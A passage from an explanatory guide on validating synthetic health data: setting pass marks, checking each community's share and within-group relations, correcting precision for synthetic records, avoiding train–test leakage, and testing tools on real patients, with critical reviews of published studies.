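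Someone who has to set a pass mark anyway can start by comparing two sets of real data. *3D-StyleGAN2-ADA*, a study of synthetic prostate scans, used the differences between two sets of real scans as a baseline. The synthetic scans closely matched the first real set on overall measures, but differed from it in volume and surface area more than the second real set did. For the smoking table, the average TVD between two random samples of 100 real people each would be about 0.08, so a value of 0.12 could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 people in each sample, the average would be about 0.03, and 0.12 would be a clear failure.

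A real-to-real baseline is the best result anyone can expect, but synthetic data that falls short of it may still be useful. To determine how large a shortfall is acceptable, the validator can follow Zhu and colleagues in damaging copies of the real data by known amounts. If a predictor trained on the damaged copies still works on real patients when the smoking risk ratio falls from 3.5 to 3, but not when it falls to 2, the limit should be close to 3.

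The pass mark should therefore be a list of limits, not a single score. For a diabetes predictor, the limits might be no impossible diagnosis codes, a TVD of at most 0.03 for each important variable, and a risk ratio for smokers between 3 and 4. The validator should write down the limits, the reasons for them, and the choice of reference data before seeing any results. Publishing all the measured values with the verdict lets people with other uses in mind apply stricter or looser limits.

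## Checking each community separately

A dataset can meet limits like these and still misrepresent a small community, because each limit applies to the population as a whole. If a generator leaves out a community that makes up 2% of the population, the TVD for community membership is only 0.02. The validator therefore has to repeat the comparison for each community on the developer's list, checking that the community has the right share of the records and that the relations between variables are right among its members.

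### Listing the communities and their references

The list starts from the written statement of whom the tool is for. For each community, the validator adds a source for its size, a source for its members' health, and the number of real people in the second source. An invented list for a provincial health app might include these rows:

| Community | Source for its share | Source for relations within it | Real people in that source |
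|---|---|---|---|
| People over 75 | Census | Provincial health survey | 1,900 |
| People in remote settlements | Census | Regional clinic records | 140 |
| Speakers of one Indigenous language | Census | Pilot study | 10 |
| Women over 75 in remote settlements | Census table of age, sex and region | Regional clinic records | 6 |

The last column determines how much anyone can find out about a community, however many synthetic members it has.

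The population that training data should match depends on the tool. *Longitudinal assessment of demographic representativeness* compares the patients in a US archive of medical images with both the census and national figures on COVID-19 cases. Suppose a community makes up 10% of residents but 20% of cases. Its share of the training data should be 10% for an app that everyone installs, but 20% for a tool that reads the scans of COVID-19 patients. The archive's representativeness also changed as more hospitals contributed and the pandemic moved between groups, so a report should date both the training data and the population figures used for comparison.

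Bi and colleagues point out that "subgroup" can mean a cluster that a model finds, a rare region of the data, or a group defined by outside criteria. A generator may reproduce every cluster and still misrepresent a language community whose members are spread across several clusters. The validator should use the outside definitions, because those describe the people who will use the tool.

The 240 intersectional combinations counted earlier become 629 subgroups if we include those defined by only some of the attributes. The developer should name a few in advance, choosing those where the disease, access to care or use of technology is likely to differ. A scan of the rest is exploratory.

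### Measuring a community's share

Bhanot, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *The Problem of Fairness in Synthetic Healthcare Data*, adapted a measure that researchers had used to compare the people enrolled in a clinical trial with the people the trial was meant to represent. For any group, they define

log disparity = ln[ odds(synthetic) / odds(real) ], where odds(p) = p / (1 − p)

Here p is the group's share of the records and ln is the natural logarithm. A score of 0 means that the shares match, and a negative score means that the synthetic data contain too few members of the group. (The paper's methods section prints the fraction upside down in one place, which would reverse the sign.)

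Suppose a community makes up 5% of the population and 3% of the synthetic data. Its odds are 0.05/0.95 = 0.0526 in the population and 0.03/0.97 = 0.0309 in the synthetic data. The ratio of the synthetic odds to the population odds is 0.588, and its natural logarithm is −0.53.

Bhanot and colleagues call a group adequately represented if the ratio of odds is between 0.9 and 1/0.9, which means a score within 0.105 of zero. They call it highly under-represented if the score is below ln(0.8), or −0.223, and the community in the example is far below that limit. They adapted these bands from the "80 percent rule", a US guideline on employment discrimination, and made them stricter. No health evidence shows that a ratio of 0.9 is safe or that 0.8 is harmful.

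*MedEqualizer* uses the same name and bands for the ratio of shares rather than odds. The difference hardly matters for a small group (−0.51 with shares, −0.53 with odds). But if a majority falls from 71% of the records to 68%, the odds version gives −0.14, which counts as under-represented, while the share version gives −0.04, which counts as adequate.

Bhanot and colleagues applied their measure to data from earlier studies that had used HealthGAN, a GAN for health records. One dataset was a synthetic version of part of MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. It contained far too many white and Asian patients, and far too few black patients and patients who died. Checking combinations of attributes located the errors more precisely. The excess of white patients, for example, was concentrated among men aged 81 or over.

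These results concern only one generator, but the later comparison in *MedEqualizer* found similar problems with three GANs on MIMIC-III. Combining race, age, sex and survival gave 80 subgroups. Depending on the GAN, 22 to 31 of these subgroups fell inside the adequate band, and 21 to 25 were highly under-represented. Some of these errors are probably due to chance, because even a perfect generator would miss the band more than half the time for a subgroup that should have 20 records.

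### Testing many subgroups at once

To separate chance from real errors, Bhanot and colleagues test whether the two shares differ:

z = (p_S − p_R) / √( p(1 − p)/n_S + p(1 − p)/n_R )

A two-proportion z-test compares a community's share of the synthetic data, p_S, with its share of the real data, p_R: z = (p_S − p_R) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_S + 1/n_R)], where n_S and n_R are the numbers of records in each dataset and p is the community's share of both datasets together. For very small groups, Fisher's exact test replaces the z-test. With 1,000 records in each dataset, a community that makes up 5% of the real data and 3% of the synthetic data has z = −2.28. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

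That would normally count as significant, but the validator runs many tests. The MIMIC-III attributes define 269 subgroups, counting those that use only some of the attributes. At the usual 5% level, a perfect generator would still produce about 13 false alarms. Bhanot and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one below 0.05 × k/269, where k is its position in the list. It flags the subgroup with that p-value and all those before it. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged subgroups at about 5%.

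However, the procedure also misses more real errors. Our community is missing two fifths of its members, but with a p-value of 0.02 it would be flagged only if more than 100 other subgroups had equally small p-values. A non-significant result therefore does not show that a small community has the right share.

Generating more records measures a community's share of the generator's output more precisely, and 100,000 records are enough to measure it almost exactly. If the check is only whether the generator has reproduced its seed data, the community's share of that data is also known, so a fall from 5% to 3% would be unmistakable. If the reference is a survey of the target population, the survey's sampling error remains.

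Bi and colleagues warn that error is hard to estimate in small groups, which can easily stand out by chance. Someone who scans 269 subgroups and reports the worst one will usually overstate its error. The validator should measure that subgroup's error again with a fresh synthetic batch and, where possible, real records that were not used in the scan.

### Missing labels and missing communities

All these calculations assume that we know which community each patient belongs to. *MedEqualizer* excluded patients whose race was blank or recorded as impossible to obtain, but 15.2% of the remaining patients were still labelled "Unknown", and only 7.6% were labelled "Black". The true share of black patients could therefore be anywhere from 7.6%, if none of the unknown patients were black, to 22.8%, if all were. That range is much wider than the 10% band *MedEqualizer* used to judge the generators.

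A generator treats "Unknown" ethnicity as another community and reproduces its share, so the synthetic data can look accurate even though nobody knows which communities those patients belong to. Dropping these patients may be worse, because if staff ask about ethnicity less often when a patient arrives unconscious, deleting the unlabelled records removes some of the sickest people. The validator can at least report the range of possible shares for each community and compare the health of patients with and without a label. Asking a sample of patients for their ethnicity would narrow the range.

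A generator can also omit an entire community. In PsyPost's *Intersectional hallucinations*, Ericka Johnson describes using a GAN to copy US census data. The original included people from 40 countries, but the copy included only 31 of them. Johnson and a colleague could restore the other nine, but only "with careful curation".

If a community is missing from both the seed data and the synthetic data, comparing the two cannot reveal the problem, because both shares are zero and the log disparity is undefined. The validator needs an outside source, such as the census, to detect the gap. Even then, the validator learns how many people to expect but almost nothing about their health. A conditional generator asked for members of this community would produce records with the right label but with medical histories learned from other communities.

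### Checking relations within a community

Synthetic data can include each group in the right proportion but still reproduce some groups' behavior less accurately than others'. The second dataset in Bhanot and colleagues' study, which imitated a US survey of how about 30,000 people spend their time, is an example. Men made up 43.0% of the real respondents and 42.7% of the synthetic ones, a log disparity of only −0.01, and the shares of most age groups also matched well. But the weekly pattern of sleep was much less accurate for people aged 75 or over than for those aged 15 to 24.

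To measure this, they calculated how closely the real and synthetic sleep patterns resembled each other within a group:

time-series log disparity = ln( resemblance within the group / resemblance among everyone else )

The measures of resemblance included the correlation between the two series, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the percentage of steps at which both moved in the same direction. Correlation scores were poor for both men and women over 75.

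The result may exaggerate the error. Older people slept about the same amount every day, and small random changes can greatly weaken the correlation between two nearly flat lines. Bhanot and colleagues note that the synthetic averages were close to the real ones. The ratio also gives a perfect score of 0 to a generator that gets the pattern equally wrong for everyone, so anyone who uses it should publish the resemblance for each group as well.

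The third dataset covered insurance claims for more than 280,000 children, with and without autism, and followed seven kinds of diagnosis over five years. For five of the seven, including seizures and sleep disorders, the trends were much less accurate for Asian children than for other children. Bhanot and colleagues use "under-represented" to describe this lower accuracy, so the dataset could still include the right number of Asian children.

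A generator may lose a real association in a community's data or add a false one. In *The ontological politics of synthetic data*, Lee, Hajisharif and Johnson (2025) call errors at the intersections of several attributes "intersectional hallucinations".

Suppose severe diabetes affects 5% of people who are neither poor nor obese, 10% of those who are only obese, 8% of those who are only poor and 30% of those who are both. A generator that learned the two effects separately would multiply them and give people who are both poor and obese a rate of 5% × 2 × 1.6 = 16%. A predictor trained on its output would underestimate their risk by almost half. A generator might also produce an invented association if smoking were strongly linked to age in the majority but not in one community, and it applied the majority's pattern to everyone.

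The validator can test the important relations one community at a time. Suppose the reference data include 400 people from a community, and 20 of the 100 smokers and 30 of the 300 non-smokers have diabetes. The risk ratio is 2, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 3.4. If a large synthetic sample gives a ratio of 1.1 for this community, the generator has probably weakened the association. If the reference data included only 40 people from the community, with the same rates, the interval would run from 0.4 to 10, and almost any synthetic ratio would pass.

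The test therefore needs a third result, "too few people to tell", besides pass and fail. Readers can judge whether a group is too small only if the validator publishes its size and the interval, and researchers often omit these even when they evaluate diagnostic tools. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review, extracted subgroup figures from 46 publications, of which only 12 reported the subgroup sizes, the uncertainty and, where relevant, the decision threshold.

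### Five generators compared

In *Probabilistic Versus Deep Generative Models*, Alattal, Draghi and colleagues (2026), from Brunel University London and the UK's medicines regulator, tested both shares and relations. They fitted five generators to two datasets. One had 10,000 people in six ethnic categories and was used to predict heart attacks. The other had 1,879 people in four ethnic categories and was used to predict diabetes. They ran each generator 150 times per dataset, then trained predictors on the output and tested them on held-out records.

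These are the results for diabetes. The correlation error is the square root of the summed squared differences between the real and synthetic correlations. The AUC measures the performance of a random forest, a predictor that averages many decision trees, and was 0.951 when the team trained the forest on the original data.

| Generator | Shares of ethnic groups | Correlation error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
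| BayesBoost (Bayesian network) | Some minorities nearly doubled | 0.38 | 0.947 |
| TVAE (variational autoencoder) | At least one minority lost | 2.02 | 0.900 |
| DECAF (GAN with a causal diagram) | One of four groups lost | 0.95 | 0.512 |
| CopulaGAN (GAN) | Close to the original | 1.44 | 0.503 |
| CTGAN (GAN) | Close to the original | 1.00 | 0.500 |

Predictors trained on data from the two GANs that best preserved the ethnic shares did no better than guessing, so those GANs had lost the relations between diabetes and the other variables. TVAE lost a minority group and had the largest correlation error, but its data kept much of the information the random forest used to predict diabetes. A validator who checked only the shares would have chosen one of those two GANs. One who checked only correlations would have chosen BayesBoost, the best generator for this task, but would have ranked TVAE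 last, behind three generators whose random forests performed close to guessing.

Averages also hid the missing groups, since the average similarity of individual categorical variables was above 80% for every generator, including those that lost an ethnic group. The paper's group numbers do not always match its table, so it is unclear exactly which communities TVAE lost. The harm to communities also depended on the generator. On a measure of equal error rates, where 1 means parity between white and Asian patients, a logistic regression scored 1.06 when trained on TVAE's output and 2.17 when trained on CopulaGAN's.

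The study is better evidence about how generators can fail than about which one to use. The team left all the deep generators at their default settings, and the GANs did much better on the heart data. The heart data were also synthetic, made from the records of British general practices, so a close match doesn't show that the output represents British patients. Repeating each run 150 times averages out random variation in training, but the diabetes data still come from the same 1,879 people.

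### Why more synthetic records add no information

Generated records can make a rate look more precise than it is, as the earlier example of 40 Southerners showed, and the effect is stronger with fewer people. If the seed data include ten people from a community and two of them have diabetes, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 6% to 51%. If those ten are used to generate 1,000 synthetic members with the same 20% rate, anyone who treats the synthetic members as real people will calculate an interval from 17.5% to 22.5%.

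The mistake is to count only one source of error. Decruyenaere, Decruyenaere and colleagues (2023), in *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*, explain that an estimate from synthetic data varies because the synthetic records are a random sample from the generator, and also because the generator learned from a random sample of people. To include both, an analyst has to multiply the usual standard error by a correction factor:

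corrected standard error = usual standard error × √(1 + m/n)

The usual standard error is multiplied by √(1 + m/n), where m is the number of synthetic records and n is the number of real ones. With m = 1,000 and n = 10, the factor is √101, or about 10. The standard error therefore rises from 1.26 percentage points to 12.7, almost the same as the 12.6 points for the ten real people.

Generating even more records would not help, because the variance of the estimate is proportional to 1/m + 1/n. Increasing m shrinks the first term toward zero, but the second stays at 1/10.

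This correction is a minimum, and deep generators often need a much larger one. Decruyenaere and colleagues treated 45,222 people in a US census dataset as a whole population, drew samples of 5,000 from it, and generated 5,000 synthetic records from each sample. They then calculated 95% confidence intervals for the average age, which should contain the true value 95% of the time. The correction raised the share of intervals that did so from 83.5% to 95% for sequential models, but only from 12% to 13% for CTGAN, a deep generator.

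The same group's later study, *Debiasing Synthetic Data Generated by Deep Generative Models* (2024), found a partial remedy. To correct an average, the developer generates a very large synthetic sample, measures how far its average is from the real data's, and shifts every synthetic value by the difference. The developer must have the real data and know which quantity the analyst will estimate. Even when the correction works perfectly, the resulting estimate is only as precise as one from the real data. *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (2026) still lists a general solution as an open problem.

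A developer can get a more precise estimate by borrowing information from other communities. Suppose 10% of the wider population has diabetes, and the developer gives this figure the same weight as data from 20 people. The combined estimate is (2 + 2)/(10 + 20) = 13%, with an interval from about 4% to 27%. The added precision comes entirely from assuming that the community resembles the wider population, and ten people are too few to test that. Training a generator on all communities at once involves a similar assumption, but nobody states it or chooses its weight.

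### "Synthetic trust" and its proposed limits

In *Synthetic data, synthetic trust* (2025), a viewpoint in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard give a similar example. They warn against generating 1,000 patient records from ten Native American people, because this assumes that a diverse population is homogeneous. They define synthetic trust as unwarranted confidence in AI models trained on synthetic data, which arises when people assume that the data preserve clinical validity and demographic diversity. The calculation above supports their warning and shows that the problem goes beyond diversity, because 1,000 records generated from ten people would give false precision even if the ten had been drawn at random.

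Koul and colleagues propose three criteria for measuring synthetic trust, each with a numerical limit: the synthetic distribution should diverge from the real one by at most 10%, sensitivity should drop by at most 5% in under-represented subgroups, and the risk of re-identifying a patient should be at most 1%. They offer the numbers as examples and cite no evidence for them. Applying them to small communities also raises problems.

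They do not say how to measure the 10% divergence. If it means a total variation distance of 0.10, a community that makes up 5% of the population could be missing entirely from the synthetic data, and the data could still meet the limit.

The limit on sensitivity does apply to subgroups, but it is hard to check. To estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within five percentage points, a validator needs about 250 members of the community who have the disease. If 10% of the community has it, the validator would have to test about 2,500 people to find them.

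If the 1% limit on re-identification is an average, it could still allow a serious risk to small communities. Among 10,000 patients, it would allow 100 re-identifications, which could include all ten members of one community. Bi and colleagues cite evidence that this concentration is realistic. Attacks that reveal whether someone was in the seed data work best where a generator has memorised its input, which happens disproportionately in under-represented groups. A very close match between synthetic and seed data for a tiny community can therefore be a warning sign. Differential privacy would reduce the risk, but it would also reduce accuracy, as described earlier.

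The criteria are still sensible things to measure, but to justify the numbers, someone would have to repeat the earlier test with deliberately damaged data for each community. Alattal and colleagues suggest a tolerance of 0.9 to 1.1 for fairness ratios, again only as an example, and the field has little evidence for any of the round numbers proposed so far.

### Asking the communities

Statistical tests can compare only the categories and variables that someone chose to record. People from a community may know that the categories are wrong. For example, "Native American" covers hundreds of tribes. A dataset can contain the right number of Native Americans but draw all of them from one city, and no test based on that label would detect the problem.

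They may also know why people are missing. Some may avoid the hospital that supplied the seed data because it is too far away, and others may refuse to state their ethnicity because they do not trust how the answer will be used. The remedy depends on the reason, since a second hospital could supply records of people who live too far from the first, but probably not the ethnicities that people withheld.

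Consultation can also reveal missing variables. The COVI simulator made smartphone ownership depend only on age. If members of a household share one phone, its contact record mixes several people's movements. A resident could easily point this out, but the developer could not discover it from the simulated data because every simulated phone belongs to one person.

Koul and colleagues recommend that clinicians deliberately look for implausible patterns in synthetic data. Community members could do the same by reviewing summaries of the data and a few invented life histories. The developer should pay them, record each objection and say what changed as a result. The developer should also ask whether the community wants synthetic versions of its members at all, since no measure of fidelity can show this.

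Consulting communities is mainly useful for deciding what to measure and whom to recruit. The people who attend a meeting may not be typical of their community, and nobody can estimate a disease rate by asking them. There is also little evidence on how much consultation improves synthetic data. Koul and colleagues call for trust and collaboration with under-represented communities, but they do so in an opinion piece, and none of the three studies that measured subgroups reports consulting any such community.

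### Correcting the data or making people up

If a community is under-represented in the seed data, a faithful generator will under-represent it in the synthetic data too. Koul and colleagues argue that synthetic health data should correct the biases of their sources instead of copying them. Developers who leave those biases uncorrected are choosing a tool that learns mostly from the majority. Bi and colleagues describe one way to make the correction. Developers use a small, unbiased reference sample to weight each record in a large, biased dataset, and then train the generator on the weighted data. This lets the developer openly choose the composition of the synthetic population, and it doesn't require community labels.

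*MedEqualizer* adds synthetic patient records instead. It finds every combination of race, age and sex with fewer than 150 real patients and generates records until the total reaches 150. It discards synthetic records that look unlike the real data or that a classifier can easily recognise as synthetic. The team then retrained each GAN on the enlarged dataset. The number of highly under-represented subgroups fell from 25 to 12 with MedGAN, from 24 to 13 with HealthGAN, and from 21 to 16 with CTGAN.

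The subgroups' shares clearly improved, but the team did not test whether relations between variables within the subgroups were right or whether prediction models worked better. For MedGAN and HealthGAN, the team trained a separate model on each small subgroup. If a subgroup of 150 included only ten real patients, the other 140 records would come from a model trained on those ten alone.

Synthetic patient records are objectionable partly because of this false precision and partly because they may replace the recruitment of real patients. If a table already shows 150 patients in every subgroup, a funder has little reason to pay for recruitment, and the community loses its chance to refuse or set conditions. Koul and colleagues cite experts who fear that synthetic data could bypass community engagement in this way. Alattal and colleagues add that increasing minority groups' share of the data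 too much can distort the data and create new biases.

These objections are stronger when the developer starts with fewer real people. If a community has 2,000 people in the seed data but should have 4,000, doubling its share is a reasonable correction, because 2,000 people can show most of the important patterns. If it has ten, the developer could give each of them 100 times the usual weight in training. This would have much the same effect on the tool as 1,000 generated records, but it would still be clear that there were only ten people. Extra synthetic records may be worth trying in training if they improve results on real members of the community, but they should never count towards the number of people from that community whom the developer has studied.

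Recruiting people from the community narrows the interval much more. If the developer recruits another 90 members and the diabetes rate stays at 20%, the interval shrinks from 6–51% to 13–29%.

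## Testing the trained tool on real people

Comparing synthetic records with real ones, even community by community, tests only the data. The validator also has to run the finished tool on held-out records from real patients and compare its predictions with what happened to those patients.

### Four ways to train and test

With real and synthetic data both available, a developer can combine them in four ways.

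| Trained on | Tested on | Abbreviation | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | TRTR | How well this kind of tool does with real data throughout |
| Synthetic | Real | TSTR | How useful the synthetic data are for training |
| Real | Synthetic | TRTS | Whether synthetic patients can stand in for real test patients |
| Synthetic | Synthetic | TSTS | How well the tool learned the patterns in the synthetic data |

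Only real patients have outcomes that don't depend on the generator. A synthetic patient's diagnosis is whatever the generator or simulator assigned, so a tool's correct answer can be scored as an error if the generator is wrong about the disease. More dangerously, a tool that has learned the generator's errors is scored as correct when it repeats them. The 99.2% that a symptom checker scored on the Mila patients is a TSTS result.

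The gap between TRTR and TSTR on the same test patients shows what the developer loses by training on synthetic data. Rankin, Black and colleagues (2020), in *Reliability of Supervised Machine Learning Using Synthetic Data in Health Care*, measured this loss on 19 open health datasets, using three generators and five kinds of predictor. Of the predictors trained on synthetic data, 92% were less accurate than their counterparts trained on real data. Tree-based predictors lost an average of 18 to 19 percentage points of accuracy, and the others lost 6 to 7. The same kind of predictor did best with both real and synthetic training data in only 21–26% of cases, so a developer who used synthetic data to choose between predictors would usually have missed the best one.

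Newer generators can do much better. *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series* used intensive-care records of 38,129 patients from the MIMIC-III dataset and 113,380 from eICU. Predictors trained on the output of three diffusion-based generators lost about 0.003 to 0.011 in AUC, while those trained on a variational autoencoder's output lost 0.06 to 0.10. Larger seed datasets may explain part of the improvement since 2020, because 14 of Rankin and colleagues' 19 datasets had fewer than 1,200 records.

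For COVI, the usual "train on synthetic, test on real" (TSTR) evaluation was impossible because nobody measures real people's daily infectiousness. A validator could instead have tested a consequence of the prediction, such as whether users with high predicted infectiousness were more likely to test positive that week. This would require testing a random sample of users for infection, because testing mainly those the app had warned would reveal little about the infections the app missed.

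### How many real patients a test needs

Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 0.90 for 95% of the people with a disease and 0.60 for the other 5%, who belong to one community. Its overall sensitivity is

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.885

A developer who requires 0.85 would pass this tool, although it misses four in ten patients from the community.

To measure a sensitivity p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a validator needs about

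n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

patients who have the disease. For a sensitivity of 0.85 and a margin of five percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.1275 / 0.0025, or about 196.

Of 196 patients with the disease, only about ten would come from the community. If the tool detected six of them, the 95% interval for its sensitivity in that community would run from 31% to 83%. The validator would need to randomly sample about 3,900 patients with the disease to get 196 from the community. Recruiting extra people from the community is far cheaper.

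The overall sensitivity then has to be weighted by each group's real share. With 196 patients from the community and 196 from everyone else, a simple average would give 0.75 instead of 0.885.

### Inflated scores in a study of US veterans

In June 2020 the FDA and the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for former members of the US military, held a public competition to predict how COVID-19 would affect veterans. Real veterans' records are hard to get, so the organisers gave competitors records generated with Synthea. Prasanna, Jing and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Health Data Can Augment Community Research Efforts*, report that 21 teams took part. The three best teams later retrained their models on records from CorGAN, a GAN fitted to veterans' data, and on the real records of about 72,000 veterans. These are the average AUCs:

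| Prediction | Synthea | CorGAN | Real veterans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.825 | 0.811 | 0.760 |
| Need for a ventilator | 0.783 | 0.757 | 0.731 |

The researchers tested each model on the kind of data it was trained on, so the first two columns are TSTS results and the last is TRTR. They conclude that synthetic data inflated performance, probably because generation removes some of the complexity of real records. However, predictions of days in hospital were slightly less accurate on CorGAN's data than on the real data.

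The synthetic populations also differed from the veterans in ways that could affect the scores. About 95% of the real veterans were over 60 and 95% were men. Half of Synthea's patients were women, and their ages were spread fairly evenly from 20 to 89. Predicting which of two patients is more likely to die is easier if one is 25 and the other 85 than if both are 75, so the wider age range alone may have raised the AUC. CorGAN's ages were closer to the real ones, except that it produced 2,200 children under ten, which a simple check for impossible records would have caught.

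Prasanna and colleagues say they never tested the models trained on synthetic data on real records. Their study therefore shows that a TSTS score can be misleadingly high, but not how well those models would have worked for veterans. The models trained on synthetic data probably would not have beaten those trained on real veterans' data, so their AUC for predicting deaths would likely have been below 0.825.

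Real test data can also go out of date. In an early analysis for the competition, performance fell sharply when the validation data included records from 2021, after vaccination had begun. A validator should test on the most recent patient data available.

### Leaks between training and test data

A test on real patients gives an accurate score only if the tool received no information about those patients during training. Synthetic training records can contain such information.

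Suppose a dataset has few premature births, and a developer adds more using SMOTE, which creates new records by interpolating between existing ones. If the developer does this before splitting the data, a new record created from patients A and B may go into the training set while A's own record goes into the test set. The tool is then trained on a record similar to A's, labeled with the correct outcome, before it is tested on A. Some of the new records will also end up in the test set, where they resemble the training patients they came from.

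In *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020) showed how large the effect can be. They generated 10,000 records of random numbers and labelled a random 10% of them positive, so there was nothing to predict. A classifier reached an AUC of 0.95 when they applied SMOTE before the split, but 0.48 when they applied it afterwards.

Vandewiele and colleagues then examined published studies that predicted premature birth from the electrical activity of the uterus. The studies all used the same 300 recordings, of which only 38 came from women who gave birth early. The team rebuilt 11 studies that they suspected of oversampling before splitting the data into training and test sets. Seven of these had reported AUCs between 0.89 and 0.99, and the rebuilt versions came close to those figures only when oversampling came before the split. When it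 came after the split, all 11 methods had AUCs between 0.47 and 0.62. Correct oversampling still raised the AUC by 0.02 to 0.11 compared with no oversampling.

Adetunji and Oyewusi (2026), in *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction*, examined a related leak in the same recordings. Some researchers cut each recording into segments and divide the segments at random between the training and test sets, so parts of one woman's recording end up in both. With each woman's data kept together, their model had an AUC of 0.493, no better than guessing. They mention an earlier study that also kept recordings together and reached 0.74 to 0.78 with a deep neural network, so the recordings may still contain useful signal.

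*Predicting stroke occurrence* (2025), a personal project page and so a weaker source, reports the same mistake in more than nine published papers that used another dataset, an open one on stroke.

Any generator can cause the same leak if the developer fits it to all the patients before splitting them. The safe order is to split the data by patient, fit the generator to the training patients only, and leave the test patients untouched until the end. In cross-validation, where each part of the data serves in turn as the test set, the developer has to refit the generator each time. Someone who downloads a synthetic dataset and tests on real records from the same hospital has the same problem, and can avoid it only by finding out which patients supplied the seed data.

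### Do added records help small groups?

The most encouraging result comes from *Generative AI Mitigates Representation Bias and Improves Model Fairness* (Micheletti, Marchesi and colleagues, 2023), which used the intensive-care records of 4,192 patients with sepsis, about 11% of them black. A neural network predicted whether a patient's last measurement of lactate, a warning sign in sepsis, would be above a critical level. Trained on the real records, it had an AUC of 0.70 for white patients and 0.65 for black patients. The team then used a GAN to generate enough synthetic records of black patients to match the number of white patients. When they retrained the network and tested it on real patients, the AUC rose to 0.69 for black patients and stayed at 0.70 for white patients.

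This is the right kind of test, and the tool improved for black patients without getting worse for white patients. But the result is convincing only if the team refitted the GAN for each round of cross-validation, since otherwise the GAN could have learned from the test patients. The team repeated the cross-validation ten times, but always with the same 460 or so black patients, so the repetitions don't show how much the result would vary with other patients. The team also compared the GAN only with making no correction, and giving the real black patients more weight in training might have worked as well.

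In another experiment in the same paper, adding synthetic records for patients with dangerously low blood pressure reduced the median error in predicting 13 measurements from 8.5 to 6.8. But the error for the coma score nearly tripled, from 0.23 to 0.67, and the error for creatinine, a measure of kidney function, doubled. A lower median error can therefore hide worse predictions of a measurement that doctors rely on.

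A study of 9,935 children in a US national health survey found a weaker effect. The researchers predicted the results of COVID-19 tests and compared the AUC in 12 small social and economic groups with the AUC for all children. Adding synthetic data narrowed the gap in only about 58% of the models. The average reduction was 0.03 to 0.04. A smaller gap doesn't always mean that the tool works better for the small group, because the gap also shrinks if the tool gets worse for everyone else.

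This appears to have happened with the language-model generator FairTabGen. Nagesh and colleagues gave it 200 hospital records as examples, and the share of white patients fell from 81.8% in the real data to 51.2% in the synthetic data. They then trained a model on the synthetic data to predict whether a patient would stay more than four days. The gap between the shares of white and black patients it flagged fell from 6.5 percentage points to 0.1. But the model's AUC on real patients was 0.644, compared with 0.851 for a model trained on real data.

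Flagging patients at random would also flag equal shares of each group, so near-equality means little when accuracy has fallen this far. The paper also reports that precision (the share of flagged patients who stay longer) and recall (sensitivity) both rose above 90%, which is hard to reconcile with an AUC of 0.644 on the same test patients. DECAF, a GAN designed to produce fair data, kept an AUC of 0.816 in the same comparison and reduced the difference to 1.2 points. But it did worse than the real data on the paper's other fairness measure, which is how much predictions change when only the patient's recorded race changes.

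The rare kidney cancer mentioned earlier is an encouraging example for medical images, but it shows a gain for a disease, not for a community. For instance, a developer who adds synthetic pictures of rashes on dark skin would have to test the tool on real photographs of dark-skinned patients, keeping all pictures of the same patient in either the training set or the test set.

The evidence supports trying augmentation but not relying on it. Developers should report each group's score on real patients before and after augmentation, along with the gap between groups. They should also compare these results with those from giving the real records more weight instead.

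### Synthetic patients as a test set for small subgroups

If a community is too small to supply 196 real cases, a developer may want to generate synthetic ones. The intensive-care study tested this idea. Its researchers used 45% of each dataset to fit a generator, another 45% to train predictors of death and of stays longer than three days, and the remaining 10% to choose the best version of each predictor. Combining four age bands, two sexes and four ethnic categories gave 32 subgroups.

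For each subgroup, they set aside 80% of the patients in the generator's part of the data as a reference. The remaining 20% stood in for the small real test set that a hospital might have. They then generated as many synthetic patients as the reference group had, and checked whether the synthetic patients or the small real test set gave an AUC closer to the reference. The table shows the average errors for their best generator.

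| Prediction and dataset | Error with the small real set | Error with synthetic patients | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, MIMIC-III | 0.142 | 0.081 | 43% |
| Long stay, MIMIC-III | 0.067 | 0.042 | 37% |
| Long stay, eICU | 0.044 | 0.028 | 36% |
| Death, eICU | 0.075 | 0.050 | 33% |

The paper overstates this result by describing it as cutting the error roughly in half. The synthetic patients gave the better estimate in 72–84% of subgroups. The paper's percentages of subgroups are all multiples of four, which would fit 25 subgroups but not 32. Perhaps the smallest subgroups had too few deaths or long stays to calculate an AUC, but those are the subgroups for which a developer would most want synthetic patients.

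The experiment is also circular, which is a more serious problem. The generator had learned from a set of patients that included the reference patients, an advantage it would not have in practice. A hospital with only the small set would have to fit the generator to that set, and if it also had the reference patients, it could test the predictor on them directly and would not need synthetic ones.

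The objection also applies outside this experiment, because a generator with few seed records from a subgroup has to rely on records from other groups to simulate that subgroup.

A slightly biased estimate from a synthetic test set that draws on thousands of similar patients may well be closer to the truth than a noisy estimate from ten real ones, and the intensive-care results are consistent with this. But validators test a subgroup separately because it may not resemble the others. If the tool fails older Asian women because their illness looks different, a generator that has filled gaps in their data using other patients will tend to hide the failure.

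Researchers could test how often this happens by taking a large community, hiding most of its records, fitting a generator to the rest, and comparing the synthetic test results with those from the hidden patients. They should also compare the generator with statistical models that pool real test results across groups, which also borrow information from other groups, but more explicitly. Until someone has done this for communities like the one in question, a synthetic test set can suggest where to look for problems but isn't enough to justify using a tool in a small community.

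Synthetic test patients are better suited to cases where enough real patients exist but outsiders may not see their records. For whole populations in the intensive-care study, the AUC on the best generator's patients was within 0.003 to 0.014 of the AUC on real patients. An outside team could use such data for a preliminary test before the hospital runs the final one on real records. However, the researchers tuned the generator separately for each dataset and prediction, so someone with a new task should expect a larger difference until they have measured it.

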